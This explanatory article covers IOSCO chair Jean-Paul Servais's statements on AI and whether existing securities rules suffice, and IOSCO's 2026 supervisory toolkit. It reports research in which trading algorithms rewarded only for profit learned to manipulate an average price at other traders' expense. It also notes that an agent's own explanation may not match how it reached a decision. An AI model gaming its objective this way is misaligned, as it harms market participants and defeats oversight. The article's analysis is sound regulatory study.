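# Jean-Paul Servais and IOSCO on whether existing securities rules can handle AI-driven risks

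## Who is Jean-Paul Servais, and what has he said about AI and securities rules?

Jean-Paul Servais is a Belgian financial regulator who chairs the Board of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), where the authorities that oversee the world's stock, bond and fund markets agree on common standards. When it opened a consultation on artificial intelligence (AI), IOSCO (2025) reported that firms in those markets use it for automated investment advice, algorithmic trading, research and the detection of money laundering. Many of the rules that bind these firms predate generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Regulators therefore have to decide whether existing rules can deal with the risks or whether they need new rules and tools. Servais has spoken about AI many times since early 2025, and his answer is more guarded than one might expect from the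 head of a global standard-setter.

### IOSCO and the powers of its chair

IOSCO was founded in 1983 and has 131 member authorities, according to FSMA's *Re-election of Jean-Paul Servais as Chairman of IOSCO*. Its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets. It aims to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and promote financial stability by reducing systemic risk. Its Board, made up of 35 securities regulators, governs the organisation and sets its standards.

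IOSCO's members agree on its standards by consensus, and each country then decides whether and how to put them into its own rules. At a March 2026 seminar of Eurofi, a European think tank on financial regulation, Servais described IOSCO's output as high-level, principle-based and non-binding. "We do not have any political legitimacy," he said in the same conversation, which Eurofi printed as *Exchange of views on international coordination* (2026).

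The chair can steer the agenda and choose what to stress, but he cannot impose rules. He also can't easily declare securities law adequate or inadequate for AI, because IOSCO's members disagree in practice. IOSCO found in March 2025 that some regulators were applying their existing frameworks to AI while others were developing new ones. His position probably explains some of the blandness in his speeches.

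Non-binding standards can still have considerable influence. At Eurofi's Copenhagen forum, Servais said that IOSCO recommendations have often prepared the ground for EU legislation, including on rating agencies and financial benchmarks, according to an exchange published in December (Eurofi, 2025). He also told Eurofi that some 60 jurisdictions had voluntarily taken up the sustainability disclosure standards that IOSCO endorsed in his first term.

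Servais's other main post, which does carry legal power, is chair of Belgium's Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), a role he has held since its creation in 2011. The FSMA can fine firms and ban products; in 2025 it accepted 27 settlements worth about €2.25 million in total, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). He will leave the FSMA in September 2028, when he reaches the age limit. He became chair of IOSCO in October 2022 and won re-election in May 2024. On 13 May 2026, IOSCO's Board chose him for a third term, running to 2028, according to an IOSCO release carried in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Elects New Board Leadership* (2026). He also chairs the OECD's Corporate Governance Committee and sits on the boards of two EU bodies, the European Securities and Markets Authority and the European Systemic Risk Board. He often speaks for both the FSMA and IOSCO in the same speech,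 but his remarks about Belgian practice are not IOSCO positions.

### Three terms

*Technology-neutral regulation* governs an activity or conduct regardless of the technology a firm uses. If a broker must give clients suitable advice, that duty applies whether a person or software produces the advice. *AI-specific rules*, such as a duty to test a model before using it with clients, are written for AI systems. *Supervision* means checking whether firms follow the rules already in force. A regulator can change its supervision a great deal without changing any rules, for example by asking firms different questions or hiring people who understand the models. Much of what Servais says about AI concerns supervision, though readers can easily mistake it for a view about rules.

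### What he said in 2025

In the press release of 12 March 2025 that accompanied IOSCO's consultation report on AI, Servais stressed that it was important to understand AI's "transformative role" in capital markets. He called on regulators to work together so that innovation does not compromise investor protection, market integrity or financial stability. He did not address whether existing rules are enough or new ones are needed. Tuang Lee Lim of the Monetary Authority of Singapore was more concrete in the same release, referring to possible "additional tools, recommendations, or considerations". Lim then chaired the Fintech Task Force, which runs IOSCO's work on AI.

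Two months later, in *Keynote speech*, Servais (2025) told a conference of Qatar's markets regulator that IOSCO's 2021 guidance on AI remained "highly relevant" but that generative AI called for "a renewed discussion". He said IOSCO would have to consider its own next steps. That autumn he repeated both quoted phrases almost word for word.

Introducing a conference panel in Dubrovnik on 2 September, Servais (2025) said in *Supervision in the Age of AI* that supervisors need a clear framework for AI, which they could develop "by either applying existing regulations or introducing (specific) new rules". He probably meant a framework for the authorities' own use of AI, although the sentence taken alone seems to be about regulating firms. The talk covered the promise of AI for supervisors, then its risks, then "building the future of supervision". The framework is the second of three steps in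 that last part, after hiring and training staff and before cooperating across borders, and Servais ended the list by speaking of "the use of AI in supervision".

His next sentence makes this slightly less clear, because he said supervisors should lead in defining ethical principles for AI use "in finance", which would include banks and brokers too. But even on that wider reading he gave no verdict, since his "either … or" presented two options without ranking them. The wording is close to what IOSCO had reported in March about its members' practice, and he may have been restating it.

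Most of the Dubrovnik talk described how AI helps a supervisor, with examples from the FSMA, whose specialists work in a central data science team. One of their tools combines AI with web scraping, the automatic collection of material from websites, to find fraudulent offers of credit early. By the time of the talk, it had led to warnings about more than 150 offers. Another tool, still in development, uses large language models to extract text and figures from companies' annual reports, checks them automatically against other data, and estimates the risk that a report contains misstatements. Servais gave no error rates for either tool. The warnings show that the scraping tool is in use, but not how many scams it misses or how many of those it found a human team would have found anyway.

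He asked how supervisors can trust such tools if they cannot explain how a model reached its conclusion. He also warned of bias inherited from historical data, risks to the security of sensitive data, and the temptation to let the tools replace human judgment.

In Paris on 25 September, at a conference of the French markets regulator, he turned to AI in the industry itself. Servais (2025), in *Keynote speech on international work*, again called the 2021 principles (governance, accountability, testing and oversight) "highly relevant", and again said that generative AI required renewed discussion. He named four concerns from the March report:

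- opacity, meaning that people cannot see how a model arrives at its output;
- hallucination, the production of false statements that look sound;
- concentration, which arises when many firms depend on few suppliers;
- gaps in governance.

These should be addressed "appropriately and proportionally", he said, while each jurisdiction decides how to implement IOSCO's principles or be informed by them.

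The phrase "highly relevant" refers to IOSCO's own 2021 guidance, which is non-binding and was written specifically about AI and machine learning. It does not mean that existing securities rules are enough, since someone can think the guidance is sound and still think a country's securities law has gaps. Servais's call for renewed discussion also shows that he did not regard the 2021 text as the last word on generative AI. He left open whether that discussion should lead to new rules, new guidance or better inspections.

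### From "fit for purpose" to the toolkit

Several later remarks sound as if they settle the matter. In Washington on 15 October 2025, Servais (2025), in *Michael D. Gill Memorial Society Lecture*, raised the question of whether "legacy regulatory frameworks remain fit for purpose". He was talking about simplification, though: his examples were a project at the US derivatives regulator to simplify its rules and the European Commission's plan to cut regulatory burdens by 25%. He added that IOSCO had always preferred outcomes-based principles to prescriptive rulemaking. That is a general preference, and perhaps the best clue to his instincts on AI, but he did not apply it to AI in so many words. (He also mentioned "our recent AI governance framework". IOSCO had published no document of that name; when it listed its earlier AI work in 2026, the list held only the 2021 guidance and the March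 2025 report.)

Servais made a similar point in the Copenhagen exchange, where he said IOSCO's goal "is not to produce endless new regulations". He was again talking about IOSCO's work in general, and he followed the remark with an example from sustainable finance.

In *IOSCO Priorities in 2026*, a speech to a Harvard Law School programme on 8 December 2025, Servais (2025) said that "our regulations, our supervisory practices, and our international cooperation tools need to adapt". But this was his closing remark in a speech that covered retail investing, crypto-assets, AI and non-bank finance. For AI itself, he announced only that IOSCO would keep working on disclosure and governance.

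In that speech, Servais recalled that IOSCO had first monitored crypto-assets, then written recommendations for them once international standards "became necessary". He offered this as a model for tokenisation, the issuing of assets as digital tokens, and not for AI. Still, IOSCO under his chairmanship has written standards for one particular technology, despite a preference for broad principles.

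His statements from the spring of 2026 are a little more definite. In an interview with The Eurofi Magazine (2026), he said that international consistency should at a minimum ensure, among other things, that "similar risks are treated in a similar manner". This resembles technology-neutral regulation, although he was comparing countries with each other, not AI with older technology. He said that IOSCO would apply this thinking in its AI work that year, which would examine firms' governance and disclosure and produce a toolkit for supervisors. He came closest to linking AI with a change of rules at the Eurofi seminar in March, where he said that trends such as tokenisation, AI and quantum computing underline "the importance of modernising our regulatory frameworks" so that they match the new realities of markets. He did not say which parts of the frameworks were out of date, or whether modernising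 them meant adding, rewriting or removing rules.

On 25 May 2026, IOSCO published its Supervisory Toolkit, a set of questions and indicators for regulators that oversee firms using AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that IOSCO intends the toolkit to be "non-binding, non-prescriptive". In IOSCO's release, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), Servais said that supervisors need "practical and proportionate tools" to assess emerging risks while supporting innovation. He made no claim about the rules that supervisors would use these tools to enforce.

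In these speeches, interviews and releases, Servais does not say whether existing securities rules suffice for AI. He has not called for AI-specific securities rules, named a provision that AI has made obsolete, or said which of his four concerns current law already covers. He may prefer better supervision under broad principles to new AI legislation, given his dislike of prescriptive rulemaking and IOSCO's choice of a toolkit. That seems a fair guess, but it is uncertain because he also talks of modernising the frameworks.

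### Fraud and online platforms

Servais is firmer about fraud. He said in Paris that retail investors increasingly face schemes that criminals devise with the help of AI and spread through large online platforms and social media. He called investors' critical judgment their best shield, but said of education, "But that cannot be all." IOSCO was therefore engaging with the big platforms to get them to use their algorithms in the interest of consumers and investors. In 2026 he added deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms in automated advice to the list of dangers, and told The Eurofi Magazine that regulators' "traditional investor-protection lens must broaden".

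Fraud is illegal whether or not a language model wrote the advertisement, so the problem is more likely to be regulators' limited reach than a lack of rules. Securities regulators license brokers and funds but generally not social networks, so IOSCO has called on platforms to vet the firms that advertise with them, check that those firms operate legally, and contact supervisors directly about fraudulent offers, according to the FSMA's annual report. For 2026, IOSCO planned to keep pressing social media companies, search engines and internet providers to restrict and monitor harmful or fraudulent content, according to Investment Executive's *Investor access to risky products a priority for IOSCO*. It also set up a competition for teams building technology to help retail investors recognise AI-enabled scams, with a demonstration day planned for 8 October 2026 in Madrid, as Mondo Visione reported.

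At Harvard, Servais had argued that regulators must move from reacting to misconduct towards preventing it, using data analytics and AI to catch it early. On 18 June 2026, IOSCO published a survey of 49 jurisdictions on the technology supervisors use themselves. In the release, reproduced in Disruption Banking's *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026), Servais said this technology is becoming "an essential part of modern securities regulation" and needs sound governance, cyber resilience and adequate resources. The survey found that authorities mainly use mid-level technology, and that funding gaps are slowing their plans for machine learning and advanced analytics.

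## Which AI risks do existing securities rules cover, and where do they fall short?

The 2021 guidance that Servais has repeatedly called "highly relevant" is only six measures long. In it, IOSCO sets out what regulators should expect of brokers, other intermediaries and asset managers that use AI or machine learning. An annex to IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), the consultation report of that March, lists them:

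- a designated senior manager oversees the system, and someone suitably senior signs off on its first use and on substantial updates;
- the firm tests the algorithm away from the live market, including for stressed conditions, and keeps monitoring it afterwards;
- the firm has the skills to run the system, and its compliance and risk staff can understand and challenge it;
- the firm oversees its suppliers, under contracts with performance indicators and remedies;
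- clients receive meaningful information where AI affects their outcomes, and regulators get what they need for oversight;
- the data are good enough to prevent bias and broad enough for the purpose.

Regulators "should require" testing, skills and control of suppliers, but they only "should consider" the duties on senior managers, disclosure and data. Most of these measures aren't specific to AI and would also make sense for a firm that had hired an outside research team, which is probably why the text has aged well. But the duties apply only to the firm that uses the model, not to the company that built it.

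### What IOSCO found in March 2025

IOSCO said regulators should consider whether existing frameworks cover the risks of AI well or need to be enhanced, but it did not answer that question itself. It concluded that the 2021 guidance "remains relevant", that regulators must watch new risks closely, and that it may be hard to find one approach for all uses. It described what its members were doing without endorsing any of it.

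IOSCO had too little evidence to conclude much more. It surveyed 33 member authorities in mid-2024, and 24 replied, as did six self-regulatory organisations (industry bodies that oversee their own members). Roughly half the respondents skipped several questions about data, models and wider risks, which IOSCO took as a possible sign that regulators lack data and knowledge.

A separate survey that autumn drew responses from 184 market participants, 52% of them in Central or South America and 15% in Africa. About two-thirds had 1,000 employees or fewer, and only eight reported investing more than $10 million in AI. The results therefore provide little evidence about the large banks and trading firms whose failures would do the most damage.

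Participants rated whether each of eighteen risks was material, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Risk | Score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 4.26 |
| Data privacy and protection | 4.11 |
| Model issues, such as explainability | 3.84 |
| Liability and accountability | 3.83 |
| Outsourcing and third-party dependency | 3.75 |
| Fraud and market manipulation | 3.62 |
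| Hallucinations | 3.50 |
| Herding | 3.28 |

For each risk, roughly 70 of the 184 respondents gave no rating, so each average is based on the remaining 110 or so. The report's text lists fraud and market manipulation among the highest-rated risks, but its chart puts them in the middle. Herding, where many firms make the same trade at once, ranked second to last, though it still scored above the neutral 3. A small broker notices when hackers attack it but can't see whether half the market relies on the same model, so I would not read the low score as evidence that herding is unlikely.

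### One unsuitable recommendation

A hypothetical case shows how ordinary securities duties can apply to AI advice. A broker licenses a language model from a technology company and uses it to advise clients through an app. A retired client tells the app that she will need her savings within two years and cannot afford to lose them. The model recommends a volatile technology fund that pays the broker a high commission, and the fund then loses a third of its value. Laws differ in detail between countries, but five kinds of duty are common.

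*Suitability* requires the broker to recommend only what fits the client. A regulator can establish a breach without inspecting the model, by comparing what the client told the broker's app with what the app recommended. The model's opacity makes it harder to tell whether it made a stray error or favours funds that earn the broker more. IOSCO warned that a model trained to maximise profit may neglect suitability and may put the firm's revenue ahead of the client. A regulator could run a thousand invented clients through the model and count how often it recommends high-commission funds. A high count would be good evidence of bias, but it would not explain why the model recommended a particular fund to a particular client.

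Disclosure rules cover false or misleading statements about the service, its costs and its conflicts of interest. They are easy to apply if the broker promised that a human checks every recommendation and no human did. They are harder to apply if the broker described in good faith how the model chooses funds but got it wrong, since the broker may not know how it does so.

*Record-keeping* rules should produce a log of the conversation showing what the model recommended, but the log may not be enough to reproduce the recommendation. Language models often give different answers to the same input, small changes in wording can change the result, and suppliers replace old versions with new ones that behave differently. A useful record would therefore include the model's version and settings as well as the text. Better Markets (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation,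 wants firms to keep whatever they need to reconstruct an individual decision. A rule written for phone calls and emails might not require this.

*Outsourcing* duties require a broker to check its supplier and stay responsible for what it buys. But financial firms told IOSCO that they struggle to get information about models and training data. Some vendors cannot describe how a complex model processes data. Others refuse to because they fear competitors, or liability if they took the data without proper consent. A broker may ask the right questions, get no useful answers and buy the model anyway. A regulator must then decide whether the purchase was a breach.

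Senior-manager duties let a regulator identify a person who approved the system and ask what test results they saw and who could switch it off. It is much harder to show that proper oversight would have prevented the loss. If the model randomly makes a recommendation bad enough to cause such a loss once in 5,000 cases, a test on 500 cases would miss the fault about nine times in ten.

The client has a strong complaint under existing rules, but the regulator would find it harder to prove a pattern or blame an individual. Better records and more testing would remove most of that difficulty, and regulators may be able to require both without a new AI law.

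### The case for technology-neutral rules

Industry bodies drew a stronger conclusion when they answered IOSCO's consultation in April 2025. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2025) wrote to Servais and Lim that authorities should apply and adapt proven standards "rather than creating new AI-specific standards". It argued that overlapping regimes could impose different requirements on the same firm and conflict with the controls the firm already has. It gave the example of reliance on outside suppliers, an old problem that already has its own international standards.

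FIA's *Comment Letter in Response to IOSCO's Report* (2025) also argues that the technology changes so quickly that AI-specific rules will soon be out of date. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, would accept a technology-specific standard only where regulators can show evidence of a defined gap. It saw "no evidence" that existing standards were insufficient.

Both groups represent companies that would bear the cost of new rules or lose sales because of them. GFMA speaks for large financial firms through its regional associations, and FIA's members include exchanges, trading firms and technology vendors. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but "no evidence" is a weak claim when about half of the regulators and self-regulatory bodies in IOSCO's survey left several questions about data and models unanswered.

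The International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2025), whose members include banks, asset managers and central banks, was less categorical. It thought that much existing AI had operated under current frameworks without further requirements, but that newer techniques might need regulators' attention. It suggested that IOSCO consider minimum general principles for AI. In a later response to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, ICMA supported a technology-neutral approach built into firms' existing governance where possible.

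I think the argument that AI-specific rules go stale is half right. IOSCO's 2021 guidance is specific to AI, but IOSCO still found it relevant four years later because it deals with testing and accountability rather than any particular technique. Technical detail makes a rule go out of date faster than a mention of AI does. In a small example of this, CFA Institute (2025), the global association of investment professionals, complained that IOSCO's 2025 discussion of opacity focused too much on large language models. Opacity affects all deep learning, the family of layered neural networks to which those models belong. CFA Institute also thought that regulatory frameworks "may need to evolve" as AI advances.

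Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, defended the existing principles in May 2026 on a podcast for British investment managers, IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). She spoke as a member of IOSCO's staff, and her remarks are not Servais's words or a text the Board adopted. She said IOSCO had considered whether its philosophy of supervision still suited more complex AI and had concluded that it did. In her view, good governance, record-keeping and openness with investors still apply when a language model is involved, though supervisors need to ask different questions. She also shared the industry's worry that very detailed guidance would be outdated almost at once.

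This answer is reasonable for the broker example but works less well where a rule depends on something a machine may not have.

### Manipulation without intent

Market manipulation generally requires intent under US law. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Rauterberg draws on experiments he ran with colleagues to argue that trading algorithms can defeat this requirement.

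Researchers built a simulated stock market in which an algorithm traded with other simulated participants. The algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the volume-weighted average price, the average price of all trades with larger trades counting for more. They rewarded the algorithm only for profit. It learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the average price and raised the contract's value by more than the algorithm lost on the trades.

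Suppose, for example, that the algorithm has a contract to sell a million shares at the day's average price. It buys aggressively, which loses $30,000 on those trades but raises the average by 10 cents. The contract then brings in an extra $100,000, for a net gain of $70,000 at the expense of whoever has to buy at the inflated price.

Two algorithms, trained separately with different reinforcement learning methods (trial and error guided by rewards), developed such strategies. The other traders in the simulated market gained overall because the algorithm lost money to them, so in a real market they would have little reason to report it.

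A person who did this deliberately would plausibly have committed manipulation, but these designers asked the program only for profit, and it is unclear what proving the program's intent would mean. Rauterberg calls the law "arguably unworkable" for a large class of such programs. Joe Hall, a securities lawyer, raised a similar concern about agentic AI, which plans and acts for a user with little human intervention. In an article summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he wrote that manipulation doctrine assumes an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that agentic AI threatens that assumption "in a particularly direct way".

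The experiments show that an algorithm can learn this behaviour, but they don't measure how often it happens in real markets. As of March 2025, IOSCO had found no evidence that firms were using complex AI at scale in trading, and it described the related risk of algorithms learning to collude as theoretical for now. Regulators may also be able to fall back on a firm's duty to test and monitor its algorithms. A firm has arguably failed in that duty if it never checked whether its algorithm was moving a price from which the firm profits. This is a lesser charge than manipulation, but it doesn't require proof of intent. The problem is also smaller in any country whose manipulation rules depend on the effect of a trade rather than its purpose.

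Still, I find this the most convincing case of a rule that falls short. In December 2023, US Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI-specific fix, a bill that would make people liable for securities violations by an AI system they deploy, whatever their intent, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violations. Rauterberg describes this as close to a negligence standard. He would go further and have regulators focus less on intent in general and more on market quality. A legislature could lower the standard for liability for all trading, whether by people or machines, so someone can accept that the current law has a gap and still want technology-neutral rules.

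### Many firms, few models

Duties on individual firms also don't cover risks that arise only across the market as a whole. The market could be fragile even if every broker tests its model, keeps perfect records and supervises its staff, because they might all rent the same model and sell on the same morning in response to its output.

IOSCO reported that market participants disagreed about whether AI would cause herding. Some expected models, data and uses to stay diverse enough to prevent it. Others expected shared tools to lead firms to similar decisions, especially in a crisis unlike anything in the training data. IOSCO lacked the data to settle the question and could not clearly establish which types of model firms were using. ICMA doubted part of the premise because its members had not seen generative AI in algorithmic trading, and it asked IOSCO for more information about who was using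 it that way. Better Markets, by contrast, considers a "monoculture of models" a present danger to financial stability and wants US regulators to identify which suppliers the financial system depends on.

Existing rules seem to lack that mapping. Under the 2021 guidance, each firm should understand its own reliance on suppliers, but nobody is responsible for combining this information across firms. Some older, technology-neutral tools would help in a crash. Nathanail mentioned circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, and kill switches, which shut a system down. A circuit breaker works whether the sellers are people or identical programs, but it doesn't reduce firms' dependence on suppliers beforehand.

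### Model makers outside the perimeter

IOSCO acknowledged that most technology providers are outside the regulatory perimeter, the set of firms and activities over which a regulator has legal power. This also worries parts of the industry. ICMA told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that such companies might apply weaker safeguards if they believe the rules do not cover them.

IOSCO's existing approach is to hold the regulated firm responsible. Nathanail compared buying a model to hiring an outside valuer, which doesn't relieve an asset manager of its responsibility. When her host asked whether firms might use contracts to share accountability with model makers, she thought this would be "a mistake for everyone", because the firm decides what data the model can access and how to use it. The firm should concentrate on choosing its vendor carefully and being able to explain the choice to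 a supervisor.

Holding a firm responsible for the AI models it gets from suppliers means an injured client knows whom to pursue. It also gives the firm a reason to reject a model whose maker will not answer questions. I doubt that this is enough when a few suppliers dominate and none of them will answer, because a small broker has little bargaining power and its regulator may have no right to inspect the supplier.

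Better Markets believes that existing law and powers "go a long way" if regulators choose to use them, but it identifies two gaps in the US. The law does not clearly divide responsibility among the firm that deploys an autonomous system, the vendor that built it and the developer that trained it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also has trouble supervising AI vendors, whereas US banking agencies can examine their banks' outside service providers directly. Like Nathanail, Better Markets wants injured consumers to be able to hold the deploying firm liable. It also wants clear rules that let the firm recover its losses from a vendor whose defect caused the harm. Those rules would give vendors a stronger reason to cooperate.

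By June 2026, some US retail brokerage platforms were letting clients connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts and have the agents trade. Seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC about this practice. According to Foster and Sherman (2026), the platforms' disclosures stated that the brokers do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and may not guarantee that their output is accurate or suitable.

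The retired client's broker chose the model and made the recommendation, so the duty of suitability applied. If she connects her own AI agent and it buys the same fund, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing and only carried out an order. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether using a third-party agent reduces a broker's obligations, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC's legal powers are sufficient. Closer supervision of licensed firms would not answer these questions, because they concern who counts as a broker or adviser.

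### Advice from a general chatbot

In the last case, someone asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put their savings and acts on the reply. No securities firm is involved, at least at first, so there may be no client file, suitability check or licensed adviser to complain about.

In an experiment by Ontario's securities regulator, which IOSCO cited, retail investors followed investment suggestions from an AI tool about as readily as those from a human. CFA Institute believes that people often trust the machine more, and that supervision may therefore have to cover the technology as well as the individual. It also wants separate policies for retail and professional investors, which seems sensible for AI advice because a fund manager is better placed to spot a bad answer.

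When Nathanail put a few questions to a free chatbot, it first replied that this was not financial advice. Her host had tried it too, and got what looked to him like reasonable financial guidance without the opening disclaimer. Nathanail said regulators and society were not yet ready to answer the questions this raises, and she did not claim that existing principles solve the problem. She said IOSCO's members had to concentrate on the regulatory perimeter they have.

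Her host wondered whether regulators could treat anything that looks like financial advice as financial advice, whoever provides it. That approach would be fully technology-neutral, but it could require companies that have never considered themselves financial firms to get a securities licence, and leave regulators to decide when a general answer about saving becomes a personal recommendation.

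## What did the second phase of IOSCO's AI work produce?

IOSCO published the Supervisory Toolkit on 25 May 2026 as the second phase of its current work on AI. The first phase was a consultation report, published in March 2025. IOSCO had said that in the second phase it might develop further tools or recommendations, if appropriate. It did not write policy recommendations like those it had for crypto-assets.

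The toolkit creates no new rules. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) presents the tools as a starting point that supervisors can adapt to their own markets. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that they complement national frameworks rather than replace them. The tools cover the whole life of an AI system and every type of system, from older machine learning to generative and agentic AI. IOSCO also issued them as a separate extract that supervisors can take on inspections.

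IOSCO's Board approved the toolkit's publication at its annual meeting in May, according to Mondo Visione, so the toolkit is a collective text rather than a statement of Servais's own views. Lim, who led the Fintech Task Force until April, said the toolkit resulted from two years of the task force's work. Lim's successor is Hanzo van Beusekom of the Dutch markets regulator.

### The three layers

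The first layer sets out areas of risk for a supervisor to consider. Nathanail, of IOSCO's staff, listed them on IA talks AI as governance, model risk, transparency towards investors, risks to the market, and cybersecurity and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when its systems fail). IOSCO expects new risks to appear. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes its examples, which range "from hallucination and explainability challenges, to autonomy and control issues" and to new forms of bias and manipulation.

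The second layer is the one a supervisor would use most at a firm. It contains questions in four areas:

- governance and risk management;
- third parties and outsourcing;
- disclosure;
- record-keeping and reporting.

Supervisors can ask these questions on a visit to a single firm or in a thematic review, which compares how different firms handle the same issue. IOSCO pairs the questions with sources supervisors can use to check whether a firm's account matches what it does. These checks matter because the toolkit is public, so any compliance department can rehearse its answers.

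The evidence on record-keeping includes inventories of a firm's AI systems, logs of their outputs and explanations of their logic, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026). Firms should also have continuity plans for the failure of an AI system. XBRL International, which promotes machine-readable company reporting, highlights two further measures, on informing clients and on data quality. Both are nearly identical to measures in the 2021 guidance, so a supervisor who follows the toolkit will partly be checking whether firms do what IOSCO already expected in 2021.

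The third layer consists of indicators of how AI use is changing across firms and sectors. They include the number of AI uses in operation and the number of pilot projects that go on to full use. Supervisors can also study why the other pilots failed. Nathanail said the indicators help a regulator track the market over time but are less useful for overseeing an individual firm.

Suppose a regulator asks 40 asset managers about their AI every year. In the first year they report 12 systems in full use. In the second year they report 60, and 45 of those run on models from the same supplier. No single firm could have seen that concentration. This layer is therefore the closest IOSCO comes to mapping shared suppliers, which duties on individual firms don't cover.

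But regulators would first have to collect the data. IOSCO found that its members seldom use surveys, although a sector-wide survey can cover firms' AI inventories, suppliers and investments. Members more often get data from inspections, regular reporting and conversations with firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warned in its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption that matching indicators to specific weaknesses in the financial system remains hard. It said correlated markets and reliance on third parties are among the weaknesses that are especially difficult to monitor, partly because data are scarce.

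### How much scrutiny a system gets

IOSCO wants supervisors to focus on the riskiest systems. Nathanail described a risk matrix with three factors: the nature and complexity of the system, the level of human oversight, and the possible impact on the client and the firm. A program that sorts incoming email would need little attention. A language model that drafts letters to clients is more complex, but an employee who reads each letter before it is sent can catch most errors. An agent that trades for a fund without anyone approving its orders would need close scrutiny because of all three factors. Nathanail gave no weights for the factors, so two regulators could rate the same system differently.

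For human oversight, the toolkit distinguishes four levels, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*:

- human-in-control, where a person makes every decision;
- human-in-the-loop, where the AI acts but a person approves each step;
- human-on-the-loop, where the AI runs the process and a person watches and can step in;
- human-out-of-the-loop, where the AI acts and nobody reviews it in real time.

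ipushpull sells software built around the same four levels, so it has an interest in their catching on. It also asserts that no large financial institution lets agents trade at the fourth level with live money at risk, but it gives no data.

Nathanail said supervisors will "always expect to have a human somewhere in the chain". She thought firms might one day take people out of the loop, but were not quite ready to do so. For now, a firm should be able to show that people have been involved and that it can shut the AI down, for example with a kill switch.

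A kill switch works only if someone notices the problem in time. If an agent sends 40 orders a minute and its human monitor checks the screen every ten minutes, the agent can send 400 bad orders before anyone reacts. Stopping it may also leave the fund with half-finished trades. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, some IOSCO members are experimenting with faster oversight in which one AI system assesses another, an approach termed "AI as a judge" in the toolkit. The second system could react within seconds, though it might miss the same problems as the first if both rely on similar models.

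### Inspecting a bought-in trading agent

Suppose a regulator inspects an asset manager that runs a €2 billion share fund and has licensed a trading agent from a software company. The portfolio manager sets targets, and the agent decides when and how to trade to reach them. The agent runs on a language model that the software company rents from a third firm. The inspection questions are invented, but they follow the toolkit's four areas.

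The supervisor starts with governance and asks how much control people have over the agent. The firm replies that a trader approves every order, which would make the agent human-in-the-loop. She asks for the log, which shows one trader approving 2,400 orders in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 seconds without a break. Nobody can weigh an order properly at that speed, so she treats the agent as human-on-the-loop at best and examines it more closely.

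Next, she asks who allowed the agent to trade and what they knew about it. Good evidence would be minutes naming the responsible manager, results of tests under crash conditions, limits on order size and losses, and a list of events that should make staff stop the agent. Nathanail said senior managers need the skills to understand what staff present to them, so the supervisor also questions the manager without the vendor in the room. It would be a bad sign if the firm could produce only the vendor's sales slides and an assurance that the vendor had tested the product.

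On outsourcing, the supervisor asks why the firm chose this vendor and how it learns about changes to the model. The firm should have a comparison with rival products, its own test results, and a contract that sets performance standards and requires notice of updates. If the vendor switched to a new language model in March, the firm should also have the notice and the results of a fresh test. The firm would be wrong to answer that the vendor is responsible for the model, because IOSCO expects the firm to remain accountable for what it buys.

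To test the records, she picks an afternoon when the agent sold a fifth of the fund's stake in a shipping company within 20 minutes and the share price fell 3%. She wants to see what data the agent had, which version was running, what limits applied, which orders it sent and whether anyone intervened. The firm offers the agent's one-paragraph explanation of its decision. This is weak evidence on its own, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced the decision.

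She then asks when staff last tested the kill switch. A satisfactory record would show that on a given date they stopped the agent in 30 seconds, cancelled its open orders and traded by hand for the rest of the day. A firm whose plan is to call the vendor's helpdesk cannot stop the agent itself.

Finally, she reads what the fund tells its investors. The prospectus falsely states that experienced traders make all trading decisions, which may breach an ordinary rule against misleading statements. It is less clear what she can do about the poor test results or the missing kill switch, because the toolkit helps her find weaknesses but gives her no new legal powers. Where the law requires firms to test and control their trading algorithms, she may be able to order the firm to stop using the agent. Elsewhere, she might have to rely on the firm's general duty to manage its business soundly, or write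 it a critical letter.

### The review of industry practices

After publishing the toolkit, IOSCO turned to reviewing how firms manage AI. Counting from March 2025, this review is the third phase, after the consultation report and the toolkit. Nathanail called it "phase two", apparently because she was counting from the toolkit.

The review covers governance, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting, according to IOSCO's release, reprinted by Mondo Visione. The release does not list third parties and outsourcing, the other area in the toolkit's second layer. This is surprising given how much trouble firms have getting information from their suppliers, although they can presumably raise the issue under governance.

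IOSCO attached a survey to the toolkit to gather evidence for the review. IOSCO's release gave a deadline of 26 June, but Nathanail told listeners they had until 6 July. The earlier date is better supported because the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) repeated it on 8 June. In July, GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to align its work on AI practices more closely with IOSCO's review. GFMA also wanted AI developers to join discussions between the industry and regulators.

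IOSCO does not appear to have published any results from the second phase by early December 2026. The results could be useful if they include examples of good practice, because a supervisor can ask an asset manager how it monitors a trading agent but will find it hard to judge the answer without knowing what well-run competitors do.

### AI-enabled cyberattacks

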